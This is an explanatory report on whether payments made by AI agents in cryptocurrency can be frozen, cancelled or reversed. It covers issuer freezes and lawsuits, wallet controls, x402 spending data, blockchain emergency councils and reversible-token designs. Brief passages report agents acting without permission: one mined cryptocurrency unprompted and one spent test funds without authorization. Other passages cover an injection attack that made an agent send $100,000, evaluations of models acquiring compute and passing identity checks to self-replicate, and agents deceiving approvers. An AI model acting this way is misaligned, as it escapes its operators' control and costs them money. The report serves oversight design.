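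Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that a contract may fall within OFAC's authority if its developers build in a way to upgrade it. Developers who want to avoid sanctions therefore have a reason to give up control, which also removes any chance of cancelling a payment later. This incentive is a concern for anyone who wants agents to use cancellable escrow contracts.

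### Lawsuits over freezes

Some holders have gone to court to undo Tether's freezes. PYMNTS's *Tether Accused in Lawsuit of Improperly Freezing 42.4 Million Stablecoins* reports that two Thai businessmen sued Tether in New York on August 31, 2026, over 42,417,785.62 USDT. According to The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says*, blockchain records show that Tether froze the ten addresses within two and a half minutes on October 30, 2025. The seizure warrant the men cite is dated February 19, 2026, 112 days later.

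Federal prosecutors in North Carolina give a very different account of the money. They announced a seizure of more than $61 million in USDT, which appears to include the disputed tokens, and said investigators had traced it to addresses used to launder the proceeds of investment scams (the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney’s Office EDNC Announces Seizure of $61 Million Dollars’ Worth*).

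The warrant helps Tether because a judge found probable cause to seize the tokens, but it doesn't establish that Tether had a right to keep them frozen for the previous 112 days. If a court found only that period wrongful, the loss might be modest compared with the sum frozen, about $520,000 at 4 percent annual interest. If the businessmen can show that the money was never connected with a crime, they have a claim to the whole amount, though they might have to pursue it in a forfeiture case against the government.

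In an earlier suit, Riverstone Consultancy, a Houston company, says Tether froze $44.7 million of its USDT "improperly and unreasonably" in April 2025 because a local police department in Bulgaria asked it to, according to DL News' *Tether froze $44m in crypto for the Bulgarian police*. Riverstone sued on October 13, 2025, and argues that the freeze bypassed the proper procedures (Law360's *Riverstone Consultancy Inc. v. Tether Holdings Limited et al* (2025)).

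Tether generally defends its freezes by saying they follow legal proceedings, and it can also cite the broad freeze power in its terms. The outcome of the suits may depend largely on whether those terms bind someone who bought USDT from another holder and never had an account with Tether. Neither suit had a reported ruling on the merits by early December 2026. Tether releases only a small share of the addresses it freezes, so a holder who can't persuade the company may have to sue.

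Other plaintiffs, who hold unpaid court judgments over terrorism, have asked a court to make Tether reissue $344 million of frozen, Iran-linked USDT to them, according to Coin Insider's *Lawyer Behind Arbitrum Seizure Fight Now Targets Tether for $344M*. If they succeed, private claimants could obtain a recall without waiting for the government to forfeit the tokens. A freeze would also have much larger consequences for whoever holds the money, since other creditors could then compete for it.

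### Freezing first or asking a judge first

The main objection to voluntary freezes is that they bypass due process, the constitutional rule that the American government can't take someone's property without a fair procedure. The rule generally doesn't bind private companies. If the police ask Tether for a freeze and Tether agrees, the holder loses the use of the money before any judge has looked at the evidence. A court might treat the freeze as an act of the government if officials had pressed the company hard enough, but that is hard to show when the company was free to refuse.

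The usual reply is that a judge can't act quickly enough to stop a theft like Drift's, which took about 12 minutes.

Prior approval also protects the holder less than it might seem to, because a judge normally issues a seizure warrant without hearing from the owner, who could move the property if warned. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the US Supreme Court accepted the seizure of a yacht without a prior hearing, partly because a yacht can be moved. In 1993 it required a hearing before the government seized a house, which can't be moved. Stablecoins are easy to move, so they resemble the yacht much more than the house.

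But the yacht was seized under a statute that provided for later court proceedings, and a voluntary freeze doesn't by itself start any. Federal law sets deadlines for some forfeitures, but they run from the government's seizure, not from a company's freeze. In the Washington case, the complaint came 23 months after the freeze, and until then holders had no forfeiture case in which to file a claim.

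The best compromise is probably to let issuers freeze first and require a judge's approval soon afterwards. In emergencies, American civil courts can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar limit on freezes would leave enough time to stop a thief without locking an innocent business out of its money for months.

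Investigators would have to work faster than they do now. Warrants followed the freezes by about two months in the $8.2 million Ohio case, at least four months in the $200,000 case and 112 days in the Thai businessmen's case. The lack of a deadline may explain some of that delay, since investigators have little reason to hurry once the money can't move. Complicated cases and requests from abroad would still need extensions, or thieves would get the stolen money back whenever the paperwork was late.

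An immediate freeze is also harder to justify when the money is locked in an escrow contract that can't pay out for months, because the operator has time to ask a judge first. If a stranger could meet the contract's payout condition tomorrow, the operator has a better case for freezing the money immediately, but still needs a legal reason to stop a payment that the agent had authority to promise.

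## AI agents that hold and spend cryptocurrency

An operator needs help from an issuer, an exchange or a court only for money the agent has already committed. The amount committed by shutdown depends partly on whether anyone besides the agent can block a payment before it is sent.

### Who controls the key

In the most restrictive arrangement, a company keeps the private key and the agent sends it payment requests. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that an agent should never have a long-lived key in its memory or files. A separate system can check each request against rules, such as a daily limit or a list of approved recipients, and refuse to sign any that break them. The paper also calls for a kill switch that halts signing without waiting for people in different time zones to coordinate.

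The company or the operator can then stop any payment until the system signs it. A limit also caps what the agent can commit before anyone notices a problem. If the limit is $1,000 a day and the operator checks once a week, the cap is $7,000 between checks. At that limit, the agent in the earlier example would have needed 1,000 days to commit its $1,000,000. The limit does not help if an attacker takes over the agent, the rules and the signing system together, which can happen when they share a password or a server.

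An operator can instead let the agent use a key freely. Nobody then checks a payment before the agent signs it, so the operator can prevent the next payment only by shutting down the agent or emptying the wallet first.

A key can also be stored in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs a program while hiding its data from the machine's owner. This keeps out hackers but can also keep out the operator. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, describe a partnership between ElizaOS, which makes software for building agents, and the blockchain network Oasis. The partnership lets developers run agents inside such hardware across a decentralized network.

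If a sealed agent runs on a single machine, whoever has the machine can still switch it off. This prevents further payments, but if the key has no backup, nobody can ever spend the remaining balance. An agent spread over other people's machines may be harder to stop, and Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency.

Calling an agent "unstoppable" can be an exaggeration. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on the Solana blockchain. To keep running, it needs a working blockchain, money in its wallet, a computer that proves its calculations, and signed data about its surroundings. The operator runs the computer and has the key that signs the data, so the operator can halt the agent by withholding either one.

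| Where the key is | Who can prevent the next payment | Unspent money after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| With a company that enforces limits | The company, or the operator through the rules or a kill switch | The company can return it |
| With the agent, which uses it freely | The operator, by shutting down the agent or emptying the wallet | The operator can move it with a copy of the key |
| Sealed in protected hardware | Whoever can switch off the hardware | Nobody can move it without a backup or a recovery rule in the program |

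None of these arrangements helps with a payment that is already on the ledger.

### How an agent pays with x402

The best-documented way for agents to pay is x402, a standard Coinbase introduced in May 2025 that builds payment into ordinary web requests. An agent requests something from a server, such as a search result, and the server replies with a price and the web's 402 "Payment Required" code. The agent signs an authorization for that amount. A company acting as a "facilitator" checks the signature, posts the payment to a blockchain and pays the network fee. The server then delivers the result.

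The whole exchange takes about a second, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that nobody reviews the payment after the agent signs it and before the facilitator broadcasts it. The sequence therefore has no natural point for a hold or a human check.

A facilitator could in principle refuse to post a payment. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the largest facilitator handled 64 percent of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase. One company could therefore refuse most of those payments. But the operator would have to reach the company before it posted the payment, and the agent might be able to use another facilitator.

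### How much agents spend

Published totals for x402 differ widely. The Chainalysis figures come from a Chinese news report, FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, a looser count | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
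| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis | All x402 blockchains, to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 alone | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Bitquery's total is so high because it includes every payment that uses the same kind of signed authorization, whether or not it came through x402. One contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88 percent of the money. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the ledger as any other authorized USDC transfer. Ling and colleagues narrowed their count on Base by including only payments that known facilitators had posted.

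Typical payments are tiny. Chainalysis found that 87 percent of x402 payments on Base were between 0.01 and 10 cents, according to FintecDaily. AI model use was the largest category, followed by data and search services. Bitquery put the median payment on Base in August 2026 at 0.6 cents.

Much of this activity isn't commerce. Ling and colleagues traced where each payer's money came from and where the recipient sent it. They classified a payment as fictitious if an address paid itself or if the money only circulated within a closed group, and as internal if the payer and recipient belonged to a linked group that wasn't fully closed. The remaining payments went to recipients outside any group the researchers could identify.

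| Type of payment on Base | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any identified group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In one internal group, 337 wallets funded by the same source made 31.6 million payments to one address, which received about $416,000 and sent 98 percent of it back to that source. Such traffic is cheap to create because facilitators pay the fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees.

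Internal payments can be genuine. A company that runs wallets for many customers' agents may fund them all from one account, which looks much like an operator paying itself. Ling and colleagues therefore put genuine independent commerce on Base between $188,000, the amount that reached sellers in the standard's public catalogue, and $20.3 million, the amount that could not be shown to be fictitious.

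Even genuine purchases may come from ordinary scripts rather than AI agents. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million in payments. A loose test for AI agents counted payers whose small payments varied in size. A strict test also required activity over several months and either a listing in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller.

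Only 0.6 to 7.5 percent of the remaining money passed these tests, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The real share could be higher, because an agent that repeatedly buys the same service at the same price looks like a script and fails both tests. But the evidence so far doesn't support treating the headline totals as money that AI agents chose to spend.

### Why the money is in USDC, and what could change

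Hodge found that 99.6 percent of x402 payments by value were in USDC. This supports the view that freezes can act as an off switch, because Circle can freeze any of that USDC, even after payment. But Circle normally waits for a legal order, and few people would seek one for a payment of half a cent.

Small payments also make a larger total harder to freeze. An agent that spent $200,000 in payments of 0.6 cents would make about 33 million of them. If all the money went to one seller and stayed there, Circle could freeze it at a single address, but payments to thousands of sellers would require blocking thousands of addresses, most of which would also hold money from other customers. Hodge adds that monitoring systems built for people miss such payments because they are too small and there are too many of them.

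The preference for USDC could change quickly because the software no longer ties agents to a token that a company can freeze. Dune, a blockchain data company, reports that x402 now supports any token that follows ERC-20, Ethereum's common token standard. That includes stablecoins without a freeze function, such as DAI. A competing standard, MPP, now also works with Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin.

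Sellers' preferences are a stronger reason to expect the pattern to last. Nearly every merchant in the x402 catalogue asks for USDC, and an agent can't pay in a token the seller refuses. A seller who charges half a cent wants a stable price and has little to fear from a freeze. But if issuers often froze sellers' balances because of how agents behaved, sellers would have a reason to accept something else.

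Agents could also move towards payments with more controls. OpenZeppelin (2026) reports that every major card network has launched a system for agent payments. Banks and card companies can refuse these payments and often reverse them. OpenZeppelin also describes ERC-8183, an emerging standard for holding an agent's payment for a job in escrow, which would leave more time to intervene.

Some merchants on Base already use a checkout with escrow. Bitquery counted about 168,500 authorized payments in August 2026. Merchants or buyers cancelled 109 of them before completion, and merchants refunded 70. The payments averaged roughly $40, so most of the buyers were probably people. Stablecoin payments can therefore include a cancellation stage, but this data doesn't show that agents would use one.

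### Evaluations of identity checks and buying computing power

Wallet limits don't constrain an agent that can open its own accounts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in April 2025 to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 evaluations include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing know-your-customer checks to access financial services.

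AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives newer results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent, but by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60 percent. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and did worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

The 60 percent covers all 11 evaluations, so it isn't the chance that a model would pass an identity check. The tasks are also simplified versions of real ones, and AISI thought the models it tested were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. But these results are more than a year old, and late-2026 models would probably score higher on the same tasks.

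The identity an agent uses to open an exchange account matters because it can lead investigators to the person behind the agent. A court can question the operator if the account is in the operator's name. If the name is invented, the exchange can still block the balance, but the account record won't lead to that person.

An agent may be able to avoid these accounts. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that would support themselves, predicts that such agents would rely on AI models and cloud services that accept cryptocurrency, because the agents would have trouble opening bank accounts. Some of these services already exist. They give outsiders another way to intervene, since a cloud company can switch off a server after the agent has paid for it. In the earlier example, the hosting company could cancel whatever remained of the agent's $100,000 of server time, even if it kept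 the money.

An agent might not need to buy computing power. Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens. Freezing such a model's money might not stop it from running.

### Payments that agents got wrong

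An agent can waste money without trying to evade anyone. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 shopping tasks each. The agents bought financial data with real USDC from simulated sellers, some of which tried to cheat them. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of the failures involved a payment or budget error.

Agents were most vulnerable to sellers who asked them to pay again for data they had already bought. They did so in 52 of 108 cases. In one task, a seller demanded a second payment of $0.001 for a company filing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused and bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again. Sonnet spent less overall but failed the task because it had paid a dishonest charge.

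The best models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. The researchers work for BlockRun and tested the models through its gateway. The budgets were only a few cents, so it is unclear whether the weaker models would be as careless with large sums.

A control that checks receipts before signing could catch most duplicate payments. Recovering them afterwards would rarely be worthwhile at these prices. If an agent paid a $200,000 invoice twice, the operator would have a much better reason to pursue the money. Its legal claim would also be simpler than for a payment it regretted.

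Larger losses have happened outside tests. Marino and Juels report that an attacker used command injection (slipping outside instructions to a program) to make an agent called AIxbt send about $100,000 in ether. They don't say whether anyone recovered that money or the $450,000 from Lobstar Wilde's mistaken tip.

These incidents show that the x402 figures are a poor guide to the largest risks. A single mistake by Lobstar Wilde involved about three times as much money as Hodge's low estimate of all agent spending through x402 since May 2025. AIxbt lost ether, which no issuer can freeze. Agents that trade or promote tokens can also hold far more than those that buy search results. For example, the tokens in Terminal of Truths' wallet rose in value to over $1 million after the agent promoted them.

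Other agents have acted without permission but caused no reported loss of this kind. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had started mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to. In the OpenAI case described earlier, a research model spent test cryptocurrency without authorization.

None of these accounts mentions an issuer freezing money because an AI agent had committed it. It may still have happened, since public freeze records wouldn't show that an agent was involved.

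### Whether cryptocurrency makes agents harder to supervise

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency and smart contracts give agents new ways to cause harm. The first, "autonomy", means that an agent can make payments that nobody can easily stop or reverse if it avoids exchanges and other control points. The second, "anonymity", means that investigators may be unable to connect harmful payments to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent made them. The third, "automaticity", means that contracts can pay the agent's collaborators without further action from the agent.

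In the paper's main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Shutting down the agent doesn't remove the contract, so the problem can keep growing as more victims add money. Circle could block further deposits of USDC, but not of ether.

Marino and Juels argue that evaluators should treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because an agent can exchange it for computing power and other resources. But an agent could buy the same things with a bank card, so the case for treating cryptocurrency differently has to rest on how hard its payments are to block or reverse.

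They also respond to the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. They say agents can operate at scale, make errors and adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them. This is a good reason to expect more harm, but it doesn't clearly show that the harm is a new kind. An operator trying to stop a payment faces much the same obstacles whether or not it is.

The contrary view is that blockchains could make agents easier to control. Allen and colleagues note that people do business through incomplete contracts and rely on courts and reputation to fill the gaps. Agents respond less to lawsuits or a bad reputation, so exact rules that make bad actions impossible or expensive may work better. An agent could run inside protected hardware that certifies which program it ran. A wallet could also block any payment above its limit, whatever reasons the agent gave.

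Public ledgers also make agents' spending easier to supervise. Ling, Hodge and Bitquery could study x402 payments without asking the companies involved for their records, whereas a bank normally shows an account only to its customer and the authorities. An operator could monitor an agent's address continuously and react within seconds.

That transparency has limits, since none of the same studies could determine from the ledger who controlled each address or whether an AI was behind it. A bank sees only its own accounts but usually knows whose they are. Protected hardware can also prove that an agent ran a particular program while hiding its instructions and data from outsiders.

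A programmable limit of $1,000 per payment would have prevented two recent losses, Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip and AIxbt's $100,000 transfer, provided that neither the agent nor the attacker could change the limit. Marino and Juels recommend spending limits, wallets that require a person's signature, and kill switches for contracts that agents create.

Marino and Juels's argument is much stronger for agents without such a wallet. They warn that an agent may learn to use cryptocurrency even if its developer never gave it the tools. It would then have no reason to set limits on itself, and outsiders might see only an unlabelled address. Until the agent pays, an operator who sets up the wallet carefully can probably supervise it at least as well as if it used a bank card. Once the agent has paid, a bank usually has more power to get the money back.

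Marino and Juels suggest requiring human approval for unusual payments, but note that an agent might deceive the person into agreeing. Approving every small payment would also be impossible for some agents. One wallet on Base paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days. For an agent like that, a cap on total daily spending is more realistic, with human approval only for payments large enough to justify the delay.

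## Emergency powers over blockchains and designs for reversible payments

Stablecoin issuers cannot freeze ether that an agent has paid to someone or locked in a contract. The people who run the blockchain can sometimes still move it, and have done so after several large thefts. They are much less likely to do so over a disputed payment of $200,000, so some researchers want to make payments reversible.

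### Who can step in, and how well it works

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, classify emergency powers by who may use them and how widely they reach. The power may belong to a fixed group of keyholders, a council with a limited mandate, or everyone who can vote on the rules. An action may affect a whole blockchain, one asset, one application, one feature of an application, or particular accounts. Halting a whole blockchain to stop a thief also blocks every honest user's transactions.

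Elem and Talmon's data cover 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. Someone could in theory have intervened in 601 of them, which involved losses of $9.6 billion, and someone did in 130. Those 130 cases account for 78 percent of the $9.6 billion, so people mostly intervene in the largest thefts. Elem and Talmon verified the timing and outcome of 52 interventions, including freezes by issuers.

| Who acted | Typical time to contain the theft | Cases | Losses prevented | Average success |
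|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | About 30 minutes | 38 | $550 million | 38.0% |
| A council | 60 to 90 minutes | 9 | $880 million | 54.4% |
| A vote | Days to weeks | 5 | $170 million | 87.8% |

The success rate for votes is misleading. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that it rests on five mixed cases. Two of these, on the Sui and Gnosis blockchains, account for nearly all of the $170 million, and in both someone had frozen the money before the vote, which decided who would get it. The councils' lead over keyholders is also weak evidence, because it rests on nine cases and the two groups may have faced different kinds of theft.

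Actions against particular accounts or features did no worse than actions against whole applications or networks, with an average success of 43.5 percent compared with 40.4 percent. But a narrow action can still fail to stop most of the money, as when the company behind the Sonic blockchain froze a suspected thief's addresses within two hours and 78.5 percent of the funds escaped.

An emergency power can also expire before anyone needs it. When a thief attacked the trading platform Balancer in November 2025, the team could no longer pause some older pools because it had given itself that power only for a fixed period. It paused the newer pools and contained the loss there.

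The case against having such powers is that they make a network less trustworthy even when nobody uses them. Elem and Talmon put the trade-off into a formula:

expected cost = C + Σ Pr(h) × (T × D(h) + B)

C is the standing cost of letting somebody override the rules, Pr(h) is the chance of an incident of type h, T is the time needed to contain it, D(h) is the loss per minute and B is the disruption to other users. Suppose a network has a 1 percent chance of a theft that drains $1 million a minute. If keyholders would stop it in 30 minutes and a council in 75, choosing the keyholders reduces the expected loss by 45 × $1 million × 1 percent, or $450,000. Assuming the disruption is the same, the network should prefer the council if giving keyholders the power would cost over $450,000 more in lost trust than giving it to the council.

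C is very hard to measure. Elem and Talmon estimate part of it by running software that scores the tone of words on 271 forum and social media posts about interventions. They report an average of +0.028 on a scale from −1 to +1, and conclude that communities tend to accept interventions. That figure appears to be the average of ten groups of posts, some much larger than others. Weighting each post equally gives about +0.007. Both results are close to neutral, and they don't measure how many users or investors a network would lose.

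### The DAO, Cetus and Arbitrum

In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. The contract's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do. Returning the ether to investors required most of the network to agree to change the ledger. In July most of those running Ethereum did so by adopting new software, which moved the ether to a contract from which investors got their money back. A minority rejected the change and kept the old ledger going as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic.

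Sui's validators, the operators who process its transactions, acted much faster after a thief took $220 million from the trading platform Cetus in May 2025. They refused to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses, which froze $162 million. Cetus then asked for a vote on recovering the money. Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake (the coins that give them voting weight) voted yes, while the Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral. The money went to an address shared by Cetus, the foundation and a security firm, which required four of six signatures.

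Arbitrum gives emergency powers to a 12-member Security Council, and nine members must approve an action. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council's own notice, reports that on April 21 it moved 30,766 ether out of an address belonging to the KelpDAO thief. Because the council didn't have the thief's key, it temporarily changed one of the network's core contracts, moved the ether to an address where it would stay frozen, and then restored the contract.

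Most people who replied to the notice approved, but several were uneasy about the precedent. One pointed out that the council could use the same power against any address. Others asked for published rules on who may request an action and what evidence the council needs. The council had apparently published no such rules.

Returning the ether took far longer than freezing it. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, asked Arbitrum's token holders to release it to a fund for the theft's victims. They estimated this would take 49 days: two weeks for discussion and an informal vote, three days' notice, a 14-day formal vote and at least 18 days of waiting periods. Voters wanted to know who would be paid first, since the ether covered less than half of the shortfall.

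People with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, which investigators blame for the theft, then also claimed the frozen money. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, served a restraining notice on their behalf in a post in the same forum discussion. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP* update, a US court later allowed a vote on moving the ether to a company in the Aave group, which agreed to obey the notice. *26 May, 2026* (2026), a list of current votes, gives May 28 as the closing date. Even after a successful vote, the ether couldn't have moved until mid-June, about eight weeks after the freeze.

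The council used the power again after the Binance theft, freezing 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's voting token. Binance asked for the tokens back on November 5. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that three companies in the Binance group promised the council's members and others unlimited cover for any legal claims.

CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that holders of 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour by December 2, more than the required 150 million. Voting was due to close on December 4. Because of waiting periods, the money can't move before December 22, 53 days after a freeze that took the council about four hours. An Abu Dhabi court's injunction could delay the transfer further.

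### Why an ordinary dispute is different, and why Bitcoin is

If the agent's $200,000 of ether were in an escrow contract on Arbitrum, the council would probably have the technical power to move it. But the council has no procedure for hearing both sides of a dispute over a payment the operator authorized.

The process is also too demanding for a small claim. It would require votes from holders of 150 million ARB, worth about $20 million at the prices on the night of the Binance theft, or 100 times the disputed sum. The council's members would want protection from lawsuits, as they did in both 2026 cases. If they helped one operator, many others would ask for help. Elem and Talmon find that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80 percent of the losses in their data, so a network can get most of the benefit of emergency powers by saving them for rare, very large thefts.

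Ether on Ethereum itself is harder to reach, because Ethereum has no such council. Moving it without the key would take another change like the one in 2016, which split the blockchain, and people are unlikely to risk another split over $200,000.

Bitcoin has no such council either. Each person who runs a Bitcoin node chooses which software to use, and no administrator has a key that can change the rules for everyone. Any miner can refuse to add a payment to the ledger, but another miner can include it. To keep it out, miners with most of the network's computing power would have to reject any block containing it. Many holders consider the lack of an emergency authority a main reason to own bitcoin.

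*Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes how Binance obtained court orders in Abu Dhabi and used Bitcoin transactions to send notices to the holders of bitcoin stolen from it. The notices can't stop the coins from moving, but they may make it harder for a later buyer to claim ignorance of the theft, which matters under laws that protect good-faith buyers.

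### Reversible tokens with judges

If nobody can be relied on to reverse a payment afterwards, the parties can agree in advance that it will stay reversible for a while. Wang, Wang and Boneh (2022), in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R*, proposed this for tokens on Ethereum. The three Stanford researchers suggest a dispute window of about four days, during which a reversal would work as follows:

1. The payer posts a freeze request, with evidence and a deposit.
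2. A randomly chosen panel of judges decides within a day or two whether to freeze the tokens.
3. If it does, both sides present evidence at a trial, which may take weeks or months.
4. The judges either return the tokens to the payer or lift the freeze.

The panel might have 12 judges, or more for a large sum. Their pay doesn't depend on how they vote, and their names stay secret until they have all voted, which makes them harder to bribe. If the panel rejects the freeze request, the payer loses the deposit. If it grants the freeze but the payer loses the trial, the deposit can compensate the recipient.

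Each account has two balances. New payments arrive in a reversible balance and move to a final balance once the window has passed. The recipient can spend reversible tokens before then, but the tokens can still be frozen in the accounts that receive them. Suppose a contractor receives $200,000, pays two suppliers $50,000 each and keeps the rest. If the judges approve a freeze, the token contract locks the contractor's $100,000 and then each supplier's $50,000.

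When the contractor has mixed the disputed payment with undisputed money, the contract works backwards from the contractor's latest payment. Say the contractor already had $100,000, receives a disputed $100,000, and pays $100,000 to one supplier and then $100,000 to another. The contract freezes the full $100,000 paid to the second supplier and nothing paid to the first. Wang and colleagues concede that this may seem unfair, but argue that no division of mixed money is correct. Their rule at least freezes the full disputed amount, whereas splitting the freeze evenly can freeze too little.

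This design is better suited to reversing thefts than payments the payer regrets, because the payer has to show that the transfer was unauthorized. An operator can show this if someone hijacked the agent, but would have a much weaker case if it had given the agent permission to hire contractors.

Two Circle employees and two Stanford researchers developed the idea further in *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023), which treats reversibility as an optional wrapper. A user locks up an ordinary token such as USDC and gets a reversible version, which the recipient can exchange for the original after a window of, say, 24 hours. Users can choose different windows and judges without the issuer having to change its token. Circle's Refund Protocol, an escrow design published in 2025, lets an arbiter refund a payment or release it to the payee, but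 not send it anywhere else.

### Delays, limits and rollback for agents

A simpler approach is to delay the payment. Wang and colleagues describe a Bitcoin proposal for a vault whose owner has 24 hours to cancel a withdrawal after posting it. Reversecoin, a 2015 blockchain, gave each account a waiting period and a separate offline key that could cancel a payment or confirm it immediately. An operator who kept that key away from the agent could cancel pending payments after a shutdown without judges or evidence.

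The operator could combine the delay with a spending limit. Payments under $100 might go through immediately, up to a daily total, while larger ones wait three days. An agent could then still buy data by the second, and the operator would have time to review the larger payments.

However, a right to cancel without giving a reason is dangerous for recipients. An earlier token design let the sender take money back up to 30 days after paying. Wang and colleagues object that a customer could pay for a service and reverse the payment on day 28, after the supplier had done the work. Judges are slower, but they protect the supplier from this.

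*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes rollback systems, which need a mechanism to undo an agent's action and a way for people to request this. These systems could help strangers trade as well as correct mistakes. For example, two users might let their agents make a deal on condition that the payment is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

Rollback could also give operators less reason to supervise their agents, because they know they can undo a bad payment and whoever runs the rollback system bears the cost. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests making users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss. An operator who pays the first $5,000 of every reversal would still have a reason to set sensible limits.

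Agent software can't reverse a payment by itself. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, saves enough information before a risky action to restore the agent's own files and settings. It can't guarantee the same for effects on outside systems, so it recommends human approval for irreversible actions. Researchers also rarely test whether actions can be reversed. Ding and colleagues note that two well-known agent benchmarks, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was right but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

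### A 72-hour window after a shutdown

Suppose an operator gives an agent a wallet that makes only reversible payments, with a 72-hour window. By the time the operator shuts the agent down, it has paid out $200,000. The operator disputes every payment immediately, and the judges take 24 hours to decide on a freeze.

| Payment | Made | Window left at shutdown | Token with judges | Delayed payment the operator can cancel |
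|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 for data | 90 hours earlier | None | Final | Final |
| $60,000 to a designer | 60 hours earlier | 12 hours | Final before the judges decide | Operator can cancel |
| $100,000 to a programmer | 10 hours earlier | 62 hours | Judges can freeze it | Operator can cancel |

In the 2022 design, the token contract checks the payment's age when the judges order the freeze, so the time they spend deciding uses up part of the window for freezing it. The operator can therefore reach at most $100,000 through the judges, $60,000 less than by cancelling. Checking the payment's age as of the date of the complaint would fix this weakness, but the recipient would then have to wait for any pending complaint to be resolved before treating the money as final.

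The window also helps less if the operator notices a problem late. If an agent pays steadily and the operator reviews its payments once a week, about 43 percent of the week's spending is still inside a 72-hour window at the review. Allowing 24 hours for the judges cuts this to 29 percent.

The dispute window for money in escrow wouldn't start until the contract paid someone. If the agent had funded an escrow with reversible tokens and the escrow paid out a month after the shutdown, the payment could still be disputed for 72 hours. The operator would have to be watching for it, and the rules would have to recognize the operator as an affected party even though the escrow made the payment.

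The programmer, meanwhile, has $100,000 that might disappear. At 8 percent annual interest, a three-day delay costs only about $66. The chance of a reversal matters much more, since even a 1 percent chance of losing the whole payment costs $1,000 on average. The programmer can avoid this risk by not starting work until the window closes. Waiting is a small inconvenience for a two-month job, but it is impossible for a service that has to answer an agent's request within a second. Such a service might accept the risk when the payment is half a cent.

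### Whether anyone would accept reversible money

Recipients can always ask for ordinary USDC instead of reversible tokens. Wang and colleagues themselves expect many trading and lending services to refuse tokens that are still reversible, because those services can't handle deposits that are later reversed. Recipients may therefore be able to do little with the tokens until the reversal window closes.

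The proposed solution is a pool that buys reversible tokens at a discount. Several risk raters estimate the chance of a reversal and quote a price, and the pool uses the median quote. A rater that estimates a 40 percent risk might quote 60 cents on the dollar. At that rate, a contractor paid $200,000 for a job that costs $120,000 in time and materials would only break even. The raters must have their own money in the pool, so they lose money if they quote too high a price.

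The discount also depends on how much final money the pool has left. Its rate is

r = R × min(1, s / (v × κ))

where R is the raters' quote, s is the amount of final tokens in the pool, v is all the tokens in it, and κ is the share of final tokens below which the price starts to fall. Suppose the raters see only a 5 percent risk, so R is 0.95, and κ is 50 percent. If just a quarter of the pool's tokens are final, the rate falls to 0.475, and the contractor gets $95,000 for the $200,000. A recipient who can wait three days would be foolish to sell at that price.

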